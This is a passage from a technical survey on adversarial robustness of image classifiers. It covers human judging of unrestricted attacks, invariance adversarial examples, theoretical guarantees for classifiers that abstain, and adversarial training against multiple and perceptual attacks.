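| Attack | Share of photographs on which it fooled the network | Mean rating, attacked pictures | Mean rating, real photographs | Gap |
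|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

No attack passed. AdvPP came closest, with a gap more than five times the tolerance, but it fooled the network least often. NCF fooled the network most often and was also the easiest to spot. These gaps may overstate how easily people spot attacks in general. An attack may need larger changes to fool a network with adversarial training than to fool an ordinary one. The participants also knew that some pictures had been altered, and they were looking for signs of it.

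The participants judged only whether the pictures were authentic, not what they showed. Song and colleagues measured both on attacks against the same certified digit network. When people saw a generated digit next to an ordinary one, they picked out the generated one 76.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They spotted pictures from a pixel attack 92.9% of the time when its changes were large enough to succeed about as often. Yet crowd workers assigned most of the generated pictures to the intended digit. Two studies show a similar split for DiffAttack. Its pictures look plainly altered in the table above, but in the user study by Zhang and colleagues it scored 0.76 out of 1 for keeping the original object, compared with 0.19 for NCF. Only the class matters for the bird-or-bicycle goal, so the failed equivalence tests do not disqualify these attacks.

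Human ratings cost about £215 per attack in this study, so *SCOOTER* also tests cheaper substitutes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that accepts images, could rate a full set of pictures for about $5. It correctly gave negative ratings to between 89% and 95% of the pictures from four of the attacks, but to only 61% of those from ACA and 29% of those from AdvPP. Automatic measures of image quality did worse. Taken together, they ranked NCF first, although people found its pictures the least convincing. A newer model might rate the pictures better, but it would still be a neural network, and the pictures are made to fool neural networks.

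### When people's own answers move

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) take the true class to be the label people gave the unaltered photograph, and they assume that their changes are too small to alter that class. They object to defining the right label as whatever people say, because people could then never be wrong, and adversarial examples for humans would be impossible by definition.

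The researchers changed pixels by up to 32 out of 255 to fool ten networks at once. Each network had a layer in front that blurred the picture away from its centre, roughly as the eye does. 38 people saw the pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by a rapid series of random patterns, and pressed one of two buttons to choose a label, such as cat or dog.

People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on clean ones, but any noise might have that effect. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues added the same pattern of changes upside down. Most people did worse when the pattern was the right way up: 22 of 35 with cats and dogs, 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 with broccoli and cabbage. In another test, neither available answer was correct; for example, people might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". In all three groups,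 people chose the class that the attack aimed at more often than chance, so the changes must have done more than make the picture harder to recognise.

The effect seems to depend on people having little time to look. Elsayed and colleagues judge that the changes generally do not alter what a person sees with unlimited time. Their evidence is fairly thin, since they mostly invite readers to look at the pictures. For one spider that many participants had taken for a snake, they also asked 13 people by email to look again without a time limit. Brown and colleagues' instructions set no time limit, so these results do not directly undermine the taskers' verdicts. But Elsayed and colleagues concede that anyone trying to fool people who have unlimited time will need a better source of truth than human labels.

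*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that even subtler changes, which an observer might dismiss as harmless flaws in the image, can influence people. This effect is much weaker than a changed label, however, and the right label for a bird that looks slightly more like a bicycle is still "bird".

Studies disagree about how closely people's labels for adversarial images match those of networks. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) argues that people can work out which label a network gave, both for pictures that show no real object and for digits with altered pixels. It notes that the digit attack changed up to 14% of the pixels, often in important places. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) finds this agreement weak and highly variable. Participants seemed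 to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. When further experiments controlled for the choice of pictures, the answers on offer, the attack and the network's training data, agreement fell to near chance.

When a study uses people to establish an image's true class, the answers they can choose from affect the labels they give. Someone who has to choose between two categories, as Reznik and Sipper's participants did, will label an image based on even a faint resemblance. A tasker who can answer "I'm not sure" doesn't have to guess, and one such answer is enough to reject the image.

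### When the true class changes and the network's answer does not

An attacker can also change what a picture shows while the network's answer stays the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, study such pictures, which they call invariance adversarial examples. Starting from an image x that the classifier f labels correctly, and with o again for the human label, the attacker looks for an image x* that still shows one of the classes and satisfies

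$$\|x^* - x\| \leq \epsilon, \qquad f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad o(x^*) \neq o(x)$$

One of their examples is a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change, while overly robust networks still answer 3.

Tramèr and colleagues altered images of digits so that people would see a different digit. Their automatic method took a test digit and searched the training set for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts. In the version that changes as few pixels as possible, they grouped the differences between the two images into clusters and copied over only some of these. They also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit on the size of the change. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

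The automatic attack succeeded on 55 of 100 digits when it could change a few pixels by any amount. Successful attacks changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. When every pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the automatic attack succeeded 37% of the time and the handmade changes 88%. With a limit of 0.3, the automatic attack succeeded 21% of the time and the handmade changes 26%.

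Next they compared the networks' labels with the new human labels. On the successful pictures with changes of up to 0.3, an ordinary network's labels matched the human labels 33% of the time, while those of a network adversarially trained against changes of the same size never did. The set of pictures is small, but under the other attacks, too, every defended network's labels matched the human labels less often than the ordinary network's did. Even networks trained against changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable than an ordinary network.

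One of the tested networks had a certificate proving that it gives the correct test label to at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic pictures with that limit, it returned the original label 96 times, but its answers matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade pictures, agreement fell to 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps the original label, which is no longer right for many of these pictures.

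No choice of radius removes the problem. For each image x with label y there is a smallest change that turns it into another class,

$$\epsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : o(x+\delta) \text{ is a class other than } y\}$$

If the ball used in training is large enough to contain a picture of something else, adversarial training penalises the network for labelling that picture correctly. A smaller ball does not protect the network against larger changes that leave the class intact. Pixel distance does not separate changes that alter the class from those that preserve it. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the picture by exactly the same distance as adding random noise that people cannot see.

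A better measure of distance would help if it placed every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With the measure and one labelled example of each class, anyone could label a new image correctly by finding the nearest example, so a formula that replaced the human judges would also solve the classification task.

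A network can become this unresponsive and still do well on ordinary tests because test sets contain shortcuts. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and it remains one after changes of up to 0.4, though no person would define an 8 that way. Training on rotated and shifted digits made such shortcuts less useful and brought the networks' labels closer to people's, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended one.

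Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because networks had not yet become robust to changes this large on any other vision task, so their evidence on photographs is indirect. They cite earlier work in which changes of 25 out of 255 reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10 and changes of 16 could make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain. Brown and colleagues treat 16 as a standard radius for ImageNet, so the assumption that every image inside the ball can be given the original's label without human checking is already doubtful at sizes in common use.

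The bird-or-bicycle goal covers this kind of error without an extra rule, because it compares the classifier's answer with the judges' label for the submitted picture. If an attacker edits a bird until every judge sees only a bicycle, and the classifier still answers "bird", the classifier has made a confident mistake.

### How much unanimity helps

Brown and colleagues require unanimous taskers so that ambiguous pictures do not count against a classifier. Suppose that each judge wrongly accepts an ambiguous image as clear 5% of the time, and that three judges err independently. The chance that all three accept it is

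$$0.05^3 = 0.000125$$

A team that submits ten images a day for 90 days makes 900 submissions. Even if all of them are ambiguous, the expected number of wrong acceptances is 900 × 0.000125, or about 0.11, and the chance of at least one is about 11%.

Multiplying the probabilities in this way is valid only if every ambiguous image is equally likely to mislead people, and an attacker will look for the ones that mislead them most. Let p(x) be the share of people who would accept image x. Three judges drawn at random all accept it with probability $p(x)^3$, and averaged over many images

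$$\mathbb{E}[p(x)^3] \geq \left(\mathbb{E}[p(x)]\right)^3$$

The two sides are equal only when p(x) is the same for every image. Suppose instead that 2% of ambiguous images each mislead 90% of people, and the rest each mislead about 3.3%. The average is still 5%, but all three judges now wrongly accept about 1.5% of the images, or 13 in 900 submissions instead of 0.11. An attacker who submits only the more misleading kind gets each image past all three judges 73% of the time. Adding judges lowers this rate slowly, since ten judges would still all accept such an image 35% of the time.

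An attacker could find these images by showing candidates to a few people before submitting them. The handmade digits of Tramèr and colleagues suggest that this would work, at least for digits, because one person's impression is a good guide to what many others will see. One researcher altered the digits until they looked to that researcher like different digits, and with the larger size limit most other people agreed in 88% of cases.

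A test can also use only a limited number of judges. If each judge hesitates over a clear picture 5% of the time, three judges reject 14% of clear pictures, and a hundred would reject more than 99%. "All human judges" in the formal goal therefore has to mean a small panel, and a wrong acceptance is a verdict that most members of a larger panel would not share.

Even so, clear cases are enough for a usable test. The goal forbids even one confident mistake, so a classifier fails if it confidently mislabels a single picture whose label nobody would dispute. The organisers can discard every doubtful picture with little harm, because an attacker whose valid picture they reject can make another. Clear pictures are also easy to find. All of Tramèr and colleagues' evaluators gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% of them agreed on each of the other two. Classifiers still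 fail on plain birds and bicycles, so for now the judges' errors on borderline pictures hardly affect the outcome.

Judges' errors will matter more as classifiers improve. Once a classifier handles every obvious bird, attackers are left with pictures that people might or might not call a bird, which judges label least reliably. One unanimous error on such a picture would count as a broken defence even if the classifier was right. Brown and colleagues let defenders appeal, but an appeal only sends the same picture to other people. The classifier's best protection is to abstain whenever a picture is even slightly doubtful, because an abstention is never a confident error, whatever the judges decide. But it must then recognise which pictures people would find doubtful, and attackers can try to cause errors in that step too.

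## Theory: what can be guaranteed when any image is allowed

A classifier that abstains on doubtful images needs a rule for recognising them. If its assumptions hold, a theorem can show that the rule works on every image, which testing cannot do. Most theorems in this area are about learning methods. They guarantee that a classifier trained in a particular way will seldom be wrong, whatever inputs it later receives, whereas a certificate is a proof about one trained network.

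### Why a guarantee needs abstention

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons why no method can guarantee accurate labels on arbitrary inputs. First, the training data may not determine the label of an input far from them. Lung scans from before 2019 include no COVID-19 cases, so two classifiers can agree on all of those scans and still disagree on scans of COVID-19 patients. Second, an attacker who finds one misclassified input can submit it every time, which makes the error rate 100%.

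An abstention rule fixed in advance does not solve the second problem, because the attacker can still look for one error among the images the classifier accepts. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give the learner the unlabeled test inputs before it chooses where to abstain. A thousand copies of one odd image stand out in a batch even if a single copy would not.

### PQ learning

Let P be the distribution of the training images and Q the distribution of the test images. Q can be anything, including a distribution that an attacker designed. The learner receives n labelled images from P and n unlabelled images from Q. It returns a classifier h and a set S of images on which it will answer, and it abstains everywhere else. With o(x) again for the right label, two numbers measure its performance:

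$$\text{rej}_P = \Pr_{x\sim P}[x \notin S], \qquad \text{err}_Q = \Pr_{x\sim Q}[x \in S \text{ and } h(x) \neq o(x)]$$

The first is the share of ordinary images on which it abstains. The second is the share of test images that it mislabels, out of all test images and not only those it answers. A method PQ-learns a family of classifiers if, for every P, every Q and every labelling o in the family,

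$$\Pr\left[\text{rej}_P + \text{err}_Q \leq \epsilon\right] \geq 1-\delta$$

where ε and δ can be as small as the user likes, given enough examples. The method must also run in a reasonable time.

The definition limits abstentions on P and leaves those on Q free, because abstaining on everything is the right response to an attacker who sends only strange pictures. The bird-or-bicycle rules make the same choice when they require 80% accuracy on ordinary photographs but let the model abstain on all of the attacker's. A limit for Q still follows from the one for P:

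$$\text{rej}_Q \leq \text{rej}_P + |P-Q|_{TV}$$

The last term is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If an attacker replaces 30% of the ordinary images, the distance is at most 0.3. A learner that abstains on 1% of ordinary images would then abstain on at most 31% of the test images.

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the idea with intervals on a line. In their example, the right label is positive between two unknown points and negative elsewhere. If the training data include positive examples, each end of the interval lies somewhere between an outermost positive example and the nearest negative example beyond it. The learner abstains in those two gaps and labels every other point correctly.

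If all the training examples are negative, the positive interval could lie in any gap between them. The learner picks a number k, abstains in every gap that contains more than k test examples, and answers "negative" everywhere else. The interval lies within a single gap, so the learner makes at most k errors. It needs to see the test examples to identify which gaps an attacker has filled.

### How Rejectron chooses where to abstain

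Rejectron, the algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, extends this reasoning to any suitable family of classifiers:

1. Train h to fit all the training labels, and start by accepting every image.
2. Search the family for a classifier c that agrees with h on every training image and disagrees with it on as many of the accepted test images as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test batch, abstain from now on wherever h and c differ, and go back to step 2.
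4. Otherwise stop, and use h to label whatever is still accepted.

Step 2 uses ordinary classifier training. The algorithm builds a training set in which every original training image appears n + 1 times with the label that h gives it, and every accepted test image appears once with the opposite label. It then trains a classifier on this set. Because of the repetition, disagreeing with h on even one training image adds more errors than disagreeing with h on all the accepted test images could remove.

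Errors are rare because the algorithm stops only when no candidate for c disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the batch. The true labelling o is one of these candidates, since it belongs to the family and fits the training labels. So when the algorithm stops, h disagrees with o, and is therefore wrong, on at most a share ε of the batch.

The algorithm rarely abstains on ordinary images because new images from P resemble the training images, and it never abstains on a training image, since every c agrees with h on all of them. This argument requires the accepted set to be simple enough. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, which keeps the set that simple.

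### How many examples it needs

The number of examples needed depends on how flexible the family is, which learning theory measures by its VC dimension d. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2. They can produce all four labellings of two points, but with three points no interval can include the outer two and leave out the middle one.

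In the version of the theorem for a white-box attacker, the attacker sees the training data, h and the algorithm's code, and may then replace any number of the ordinary test images. With probability at least 1 − δ, whatever batch the attacker assembles, Rejectron mislabels at most a share ε* of it and abstains on at most a share ε* of the original images, where

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d \log_2 2n}{n}} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

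Ignoring logarithms, this is of order √(d/n). Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some families no learner can do better than a constant times √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled test images. Ordinary learning, where P and Q are the same, has the much better rate of d/n.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an error of 0.01 takes n = d/0.01² = 10,000 d examples. If d is a million, which is reasonable for a family of large neural networks, that means 10 billion labelled images and as many unlabelled ones. The full formula requires even more examples, nearly 400,000 when d is only 1.

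Imperfect labels weaken the result. If the best classifier in the family is wrong on a share η of both the training and the test images, no method can guarantee that both errors on Q and abstentions on P stay below √(η/8). Rejectron comes close to this limit. With η at 1%, the limit is about 3.5%, and lowering it to 1% would require an η of at most 0.08%. Random noise in the training labels is less harmful, because extra training images can restore the guarantee if each label flips with a probability below one half.

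### A test on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on eight lower-case letters, with 7,000 training images of each. For the attack, they took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 near-copies, each with a single pixel changed by at most 4 out of 256. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary letters. In a second test set, capital letters replaced the near-copies.

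The simplified method trains a second classifier to distinguish training images from test images, and abstains on images that this classifier clearly identifies as test images. At a suitable threshold, the method made few errors on the test set and rarely abstained on ordinary letters, both with the attack and with the capitals.

SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from the training data alone when to abstain, had an error rate of 0.81% on the capitals and 76.78% on the attack. The attack clearly worked, since near-copies of an accepted error are nearly all accepted errors too, but the second figure seems too high for a batch in which half the images are ordinary letters. The experiment supports the argument for looking at the whole batch. It is a weak test of security, because an attacker who knew about the second classifier would not send 3,000 copies of the same image.

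### What this means for birds and bicycles

The theorem limits the error rate, but the bird-or-bicycle goal is to have no confident errors at all. A 1% error rate on a batch of 400,000 images allows 4,000 confident mistakes. Rejectron is also designed to stop once the remaining disagreements fall below ε, so an attacker who needs only one success can stay below that threshold by putting a single bad image in the batch.

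Making ε smaller does not help. Goldwasser and colleagues show that Rejectron can trade one kind of failure for the other, with

$$\text{errors} \leq \epsilon, \qquad \text{abstentions on ordinary images} \leq \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{2d}{\epsilon}\log_2 2n + \log_2\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

To rule out every error in a batch of n images, ε must be below 1/n. The limit on abstentions is then greater than 2d log₂ 2n, which is more than 100%, so the classifier could abstain on every image.

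This problem is not specific to one proof. In the interval example with only negative training examples, any new point could lie inside a tiny positive interval, so a learner that must never be wrong has to abstain on every point it has not seen. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, Rivest and Sloan asked in 1988 for learners that make no errors and rarely abstain, and Kivinen showed two years later that even rectangles would require exponentially many examples, with no attacker involved. Classifying birds and bicycles may be easier than the worst case, but a proof would have to use some fact about them that these general theorems leave out.

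Needing a batch is also a practical problem. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a website could check its images once a day and review those on which the classifier abstains, but a car has to respond to each camera image at once. They also prove that the batch must be large in the worst case, because the number of unlabelled test images has to grow as d/ε², just like the number of training images.

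The assumption about the family requires some classifier in it to label every bird and bicycle correctly, however strange the picture. Nobody has shown that any practical family of networks contains such a classifier.

The enormous sample sizes are a less serious objection. If d is a million, even the ordinary rate of d/n would require about 100 million photographs for an error of 1%, yet networks learn to label ordinary photographs well from far fewer. A method can work much better than its worst-case bound, but the bound does not guarantee that it will.

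### Putting a price on abstention

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, get a better rate by changing the measure of success. They charge 1 for an error and a fixed price α, below 1, for an abstention, and try to keep the average cost per test image low. The learner again sees a batch of n unlabelled inputs. It chooses a probability $a_i$ of abstaining on each one so as to minimise the worst cost that the training data leave possible:

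$$\min_{a} \; \max_{g \in V} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[a_i\,\alpha + (1-a_i)\,\mathbb{1}\{g(x_i) \neq h(x_i)\}\right]$$

V contains every classifier in the family that fits the training labels, including the true labelling, so the real cost cannot exceed this maximum. The learner knows every term in the formula and can solve it without knowing which inputs came from an attacker.

If a white-box attacker replaces m of the n test images, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average cost is at most

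$$\alpha\,\frac{m}{n} + \frac{2d \log_2 2n + \log_2(1/\delta)}{n}$$

The first term is the loss the learner would incur by abstaining on exactly the images the attacker had replaced. The second is close to the ordinary rate of d/n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the second term falls to 0.01 with 100 d examples, whereas PQ learning needs 10,000 d. The earlier lower bound does not apply because Kalai and Kanade's guarantee does not separately limit abstentions on ordinary images.

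The improvement shrinks when errors are much worse than abstentions. If a mistake is a thousand times as bad as an abstention, α is 0.001. Abstaining on everything then gives a loss of 0.001 per image, so the bound is useful only if its second term is smaller than that. If d is a million, this requires more than a billion examples. Like Rejectron, the method relies on a training routine that always finds the classifier with the fewest errors. Kalai and Kanade note that finding it is NP-hard, and so probably intractable, for many simple families of classifiers.

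### Inputs that arrive one at a time

In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023), the learner receives inputs one at a time over T rounds instead of in a batch. Each input comes either from a fixed distribution or from an attacker. The learner answers or abstains, then sees the correct label. Its total error is the number of wrong answers plus the number of abstentions on inputs from the fixed distribution. Abstentions on the attacker's inputs aren't counted, but the learner never finds out which inputs those were.

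Without abstention, an attacker can force endless mistakes even when the family of possible classifiers is very simple. For example, suppose that the right label changes from 0 to 1 at an unknown point on a line. This family has VC dimension 1, but an attacker can keep causing mistakes by submitting points where the change might still lie. A learner that can abstain and knows the distribution of ordinary inputs has a total error of order d² log T, where d is the VC dimension and T is the number of inputs. It abstains where it is very uncertain, and answers where a mistake would rule out many of the remaining classifiers.

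For a family with d = 10 and a million rounds, d² log T is about 1,400, ignoring the constant. If d is a million, d² log T exceeds the number of rounds, T, until T passes about 31 trillion. If the learner does not know the distribution, Goel and colleagues have results only for special cases, such as families of VC dimension 1, where the total error is of order √(T log T).

*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrects some inaccuracies in these proofs and extends the approach to noisy labels. The extension covers the case of a single change-point on a line, where noise means that one observed label no longer determines which side of the change-point an input lies on. This setting is still very far from photographs, and nobody can write down the distribution of ordinary photographs either. The learner also improves by making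 mistakes and seeing the right answers, which makes it unsuitable for a system that must never make a confident mistake.

### Unlimited movement in feature space

In the results so far, abstention makes up for gaps in the training data. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* that abstention can be necessary even when the classes are perfectly separated. They consider a network's features, the numbers it computes just before its class scores. A tiny change to an image can change these numbers greatly, so they assume that an attacker can move the features any distance without altering what the image shows, but only in a random direction.

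When the attacker may submit any image, every classifier that always answers has at least one vulnerable class. For nearly all members of that class, the attacker succeeds with a probability of almost one half or more. This is because a ball in feature space can be so large that moving its centre from one example to another hardly changes it. At least one class fills no more than half of such a ball. Moving a suitable distance in a random direction from an example of that class therefore leaves the class about half the time or more, and changing the boundary to protect that class exposes another.

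The defence is to compare features with those of the training examples. If the nearest training example is within a distance τ, the classifier gives its label, and otherwise it abstains. The attacker now has to land close to an example of the wrong class, and a random line in a space of many dimensions will almost certainly miss. With k features and m training examples, all those of other classes at least r away, the probability of success is at most roughly

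$$m\left(\frac{c\,\tau}{r}\right)^{k-1}$$

for some constant c, provided that τ is much smaller than r. Abstaining near a straight boundary would not work, because a long enough movement carries the features far beyond the boundary, where the classifier answers again. (Softmax confidence has a related flaw, since common networks provably become more confident on inputs scaled far enough from the data.)

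On CIFAR-10, Balcan and colleagues trained a network with 512 features and simulated this attack. A linear classifier that never abstains had an error rate of 5.6% on ordinary images and 100% under attack. The nearest-example rule had an error rate of 4.8% under attack and abstained on 3.3% of ordinary images. With a larger τ and stricter removal of training examples that lie close to another class, its error rate under attack fell to 2.8%, but it abstained on 10.6% of ordinary images.

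These rates depend heavily on the direction being random. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can move the features any distance in any direction always wins. A white-box attacker who follows the gradient chooses the direction at least partly, and can alter a picture of a bird to move its features toward those of a particular bicycle. The experiment changed the features directly and produced no images, so it doesn't show how close to the bicycle's features such an attacker could get.

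*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that when the boundary between two classes stays fixed, enlarging the abstention region always lowers the error under attack and raises the error on ordinary inputs. This is almost true by definition, because the paper counts every abstention on an ordinary input as an error. For birds and bicycles, the added error on ordinary inputs is acceptable until coverage falls below 80%.

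### From detecting attacks to classifying them

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, within norm balls, the difference in difficulty between abstaining on an attacked image and labelling it correctly is smaller than it seems. Suppose a classifier with abstention labels a photograph x correctly and, for every image within a distance ε of x, either gives the same label or abstains. Tramèr uses it to build a second classifier that never abstains and labels every image within ε/2 of x correctly.

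Given a changed image x̂ within ε/2 of x, the second classifier first runs the original one and copies its answer if there is one. If the original abstains, the second classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the original does label, and copies that label. The search always finds something, because x itself is close enough. Whatever image x′ it finds, the triangle inequality gives

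$$d(x, x') \leq d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \leq \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

The original classifier never gives a wrong label within ε of x, so the copied label is correct. In the same way, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The second classifier is only theoretical, because searching a ball around an image for a point that a neural network accepts is intractable in general. But it needs no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power does, though he concedes that this is not certain. If he is right, a claim to detect attacks at distance ε deserves as much suspicion as a claim to classify correctly at ε/2.

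Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than the best known at the time. One had a reported accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 2.9 in Euclidean distance. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of up to 1.45, but the best classifier reached only 30% at that size. Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. Certified results, which cannot overstate robustness, fit the theory well. The best certified classifier he cites guarantees 39% accuracy for changes of up to 4 out of 255, and a certified detector guarantees 37% for changes of up to 8 out of 255.

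The reduction also indicates how hard the bird-or-bicycle goal is. Suppose that changes of up to 16 out of 255 never alter what the judges see. A classifier that met the goal could then be converted into an inefficient one that labels at least 80% of photographs correctly under any change of up to 8 out of 255. The best network in Bunzel's survey labels 75.28% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under changes of that size, though with ten classes instead of two.

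The reduction is of little use outside norm balls. Its proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and Tramèr points out that the usual measure of a sticker or patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not. The unrestricted problem does have a suitable distance, in which two different images are 1 apart if all judges assign both to the same chosen class, and 2 apart otherwise. This obeys the triangle inequality, and the images within a distance of 1 from a clear picture of a bird are exactly the clear pictures of birds. But only the picture itself lies within half that distance, so the theorem yields a classifier with no guaranteed robustness to changes. Tramèr's result therefore leaves open whether abstention helps much more against unrestricted attacks than it does inside a norm ball.

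## Training experiments: wider sets of attacks and data

The theorems do not establish how well a trained network can do on real photographs. One hope is that a classifier trained against enough kinds of image change will also withstand kinds not included in its training. Developers would then not have to predict what an attacker will do.

The experiments that test this hope keep the min-max form of adversarial training but widen the set of images that the inner maximum searches. With S(x) for the images that the attacker may make from a photograph x, the inner maximum becomes

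$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)$$

Mądry and colleagues used a norm ball for S(x). S(x) could also be a union of several balls, all images that look much like x, or all images that a generator can make from x. Every image in S(x) is given x's label y, so S(x) must contain only images for which y is still correct.

The classifiers in these experiments always give a label, and any wrong class counts as an error. A bird-or-bicycle classifier has an easier task because it may abstain, so the accuracies below can't be converted directly into rates of confident mistakes. They do show how much training against one attack helps against another.

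### Several norms at once

The shape of a norm ball depends on how distance is measured. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean distance. An ℓ∞ attacker makes tiny changes across the whole image, while an ℓ1 attacker can change a few pixels completely.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained networks against several sets $S_1, \dots, S_n$ at once. Their "max" strategy runs every attack on each photograph and trains on the most damaging result. Their "avg" strategy trains on all the results:

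$$\text{max:}\;\; \max_{i}\, \max_{x' \in S_i(x)} L(\theta,x',y) \qquad\quad \text{avg:}\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x' \in S_i(x)} L(\theta,x',y)$$

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may pick the more damaging of two attacks for each photograph. The "ideal" column gives the lower of two separate networks' accuracies, where each network is trained and tested on a different one of the attacks. In the last column, the attacker blends the two attacks, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted pixel change.

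| Pair of attacks | Trained on ℓ∞ only | Trained on both ("max") | Ideal | Trained on both, attacks blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 16.4% | 61.1% | 66.2% | 58.0% |
| ℓ∞ and rotation with shifts | 8.7% | 65.7% | 71.0% | 56.0% |

Training on both pixel changes and rotation helps a great deal, though the network scores about five points below the ideal. Attacks that blend the two lower its score by almost ten more points. The network had trained on each attack at full strength, but not on mixtures.

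Tramèr and Boneh use a simple artificial task to show why some trade-off may be unavoidable. The label is +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the label, and many weak features are each very slightly correlated with it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.02 times the label. An ℓ∞ attacker who shifts every feature by 0.04 reverses the weak features' average but barely moves the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature but has almost no effect on the weak features' sum, which averages 200 times the label. The paper proves that no classifier can get its average error across the two attacks below one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Photographs contain much richer evidence, so the proof does not show that the trade-off is as severe for them.

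On handwritten digits, their network trained against all three norms seemed to resist ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks that follow the gradient, but its accuracy fell to 52% under attacks that need no gradient. The network had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which left the loss flat and gave gradient attacks no direction to follow. Adversarial training can therefore make the attacks used in training fail without making the network much better at recognising altered digits.

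Combinations of attacks also matter outside norm balls. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026), a ResNet-50 without adversarial training correctly labelled 82.70% of clean photographs, 60.85% with an adversarial sticker added, and 12.49% with both a sticker and random bright and dark pixels. The comparison doesn't include photographs with only the random pixels, so part of the drop from 60.85% to 12.49% may not depend on the sticker.

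### A learned perceptual distance

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) replace the list of separate attacks with a single set of all images that look almost the same as the original photograph. Because nobody can specify this set exactly, they approximate it using a neural network's activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer computes from an image. Images that look alike to people tend to produce similar activations, even if their pixel values differ considerably.

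The method rescales the activations so that no layer dominates because of its size, and joins them into one long list φ(x). The distance between two images, known as LPIPS, is the Euclidean distance between their lists:

$$d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2$$

Training then uses all images with $d(x, x') \leq \epsilon$ as S(x).

This set needs a new attack. An ℓ∞ attack that leaves its ball can return by cutting back any change larger than 8, but the perceptual set has no such simple boundary. The main attack of Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalises images outside the set:

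$$\max_{x'} \; M(x') - \lambda \max\left(0,\; d(x, x') - \epsilon\right)$$

Here M(x′) is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one. The penalty is zero for distances up to ε and grows with any distance beyond that. The attack adjusts λ until it finds a misclassified image within ε. A faster version for training skips this search, so some of its images lie slightly beyond ε.

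To test whether the distance matches human vision, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people a photograph and an attacked copy for one second each, with a quarter of a second between them, and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven attacks at three strengths each, the average distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs people called different. This is good evidence that the distance matches human vision on average, but an attacker can still look for unusual images on which the two disagree.

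The next table gives the percentage of photographs from a 100-class subset of ImageNet that networks with different training labelled correctly. The JPEG attack alters the numbers that the JPEG format uses to store an image, and warping moves parts of the picture slightly. "All five" counts a photograph only if the network labels it correctly under each of the five preceding attacks.

| Trained against | No attack | Recolouring | Warping | JPEG | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | All five | Perceptual attack |
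|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
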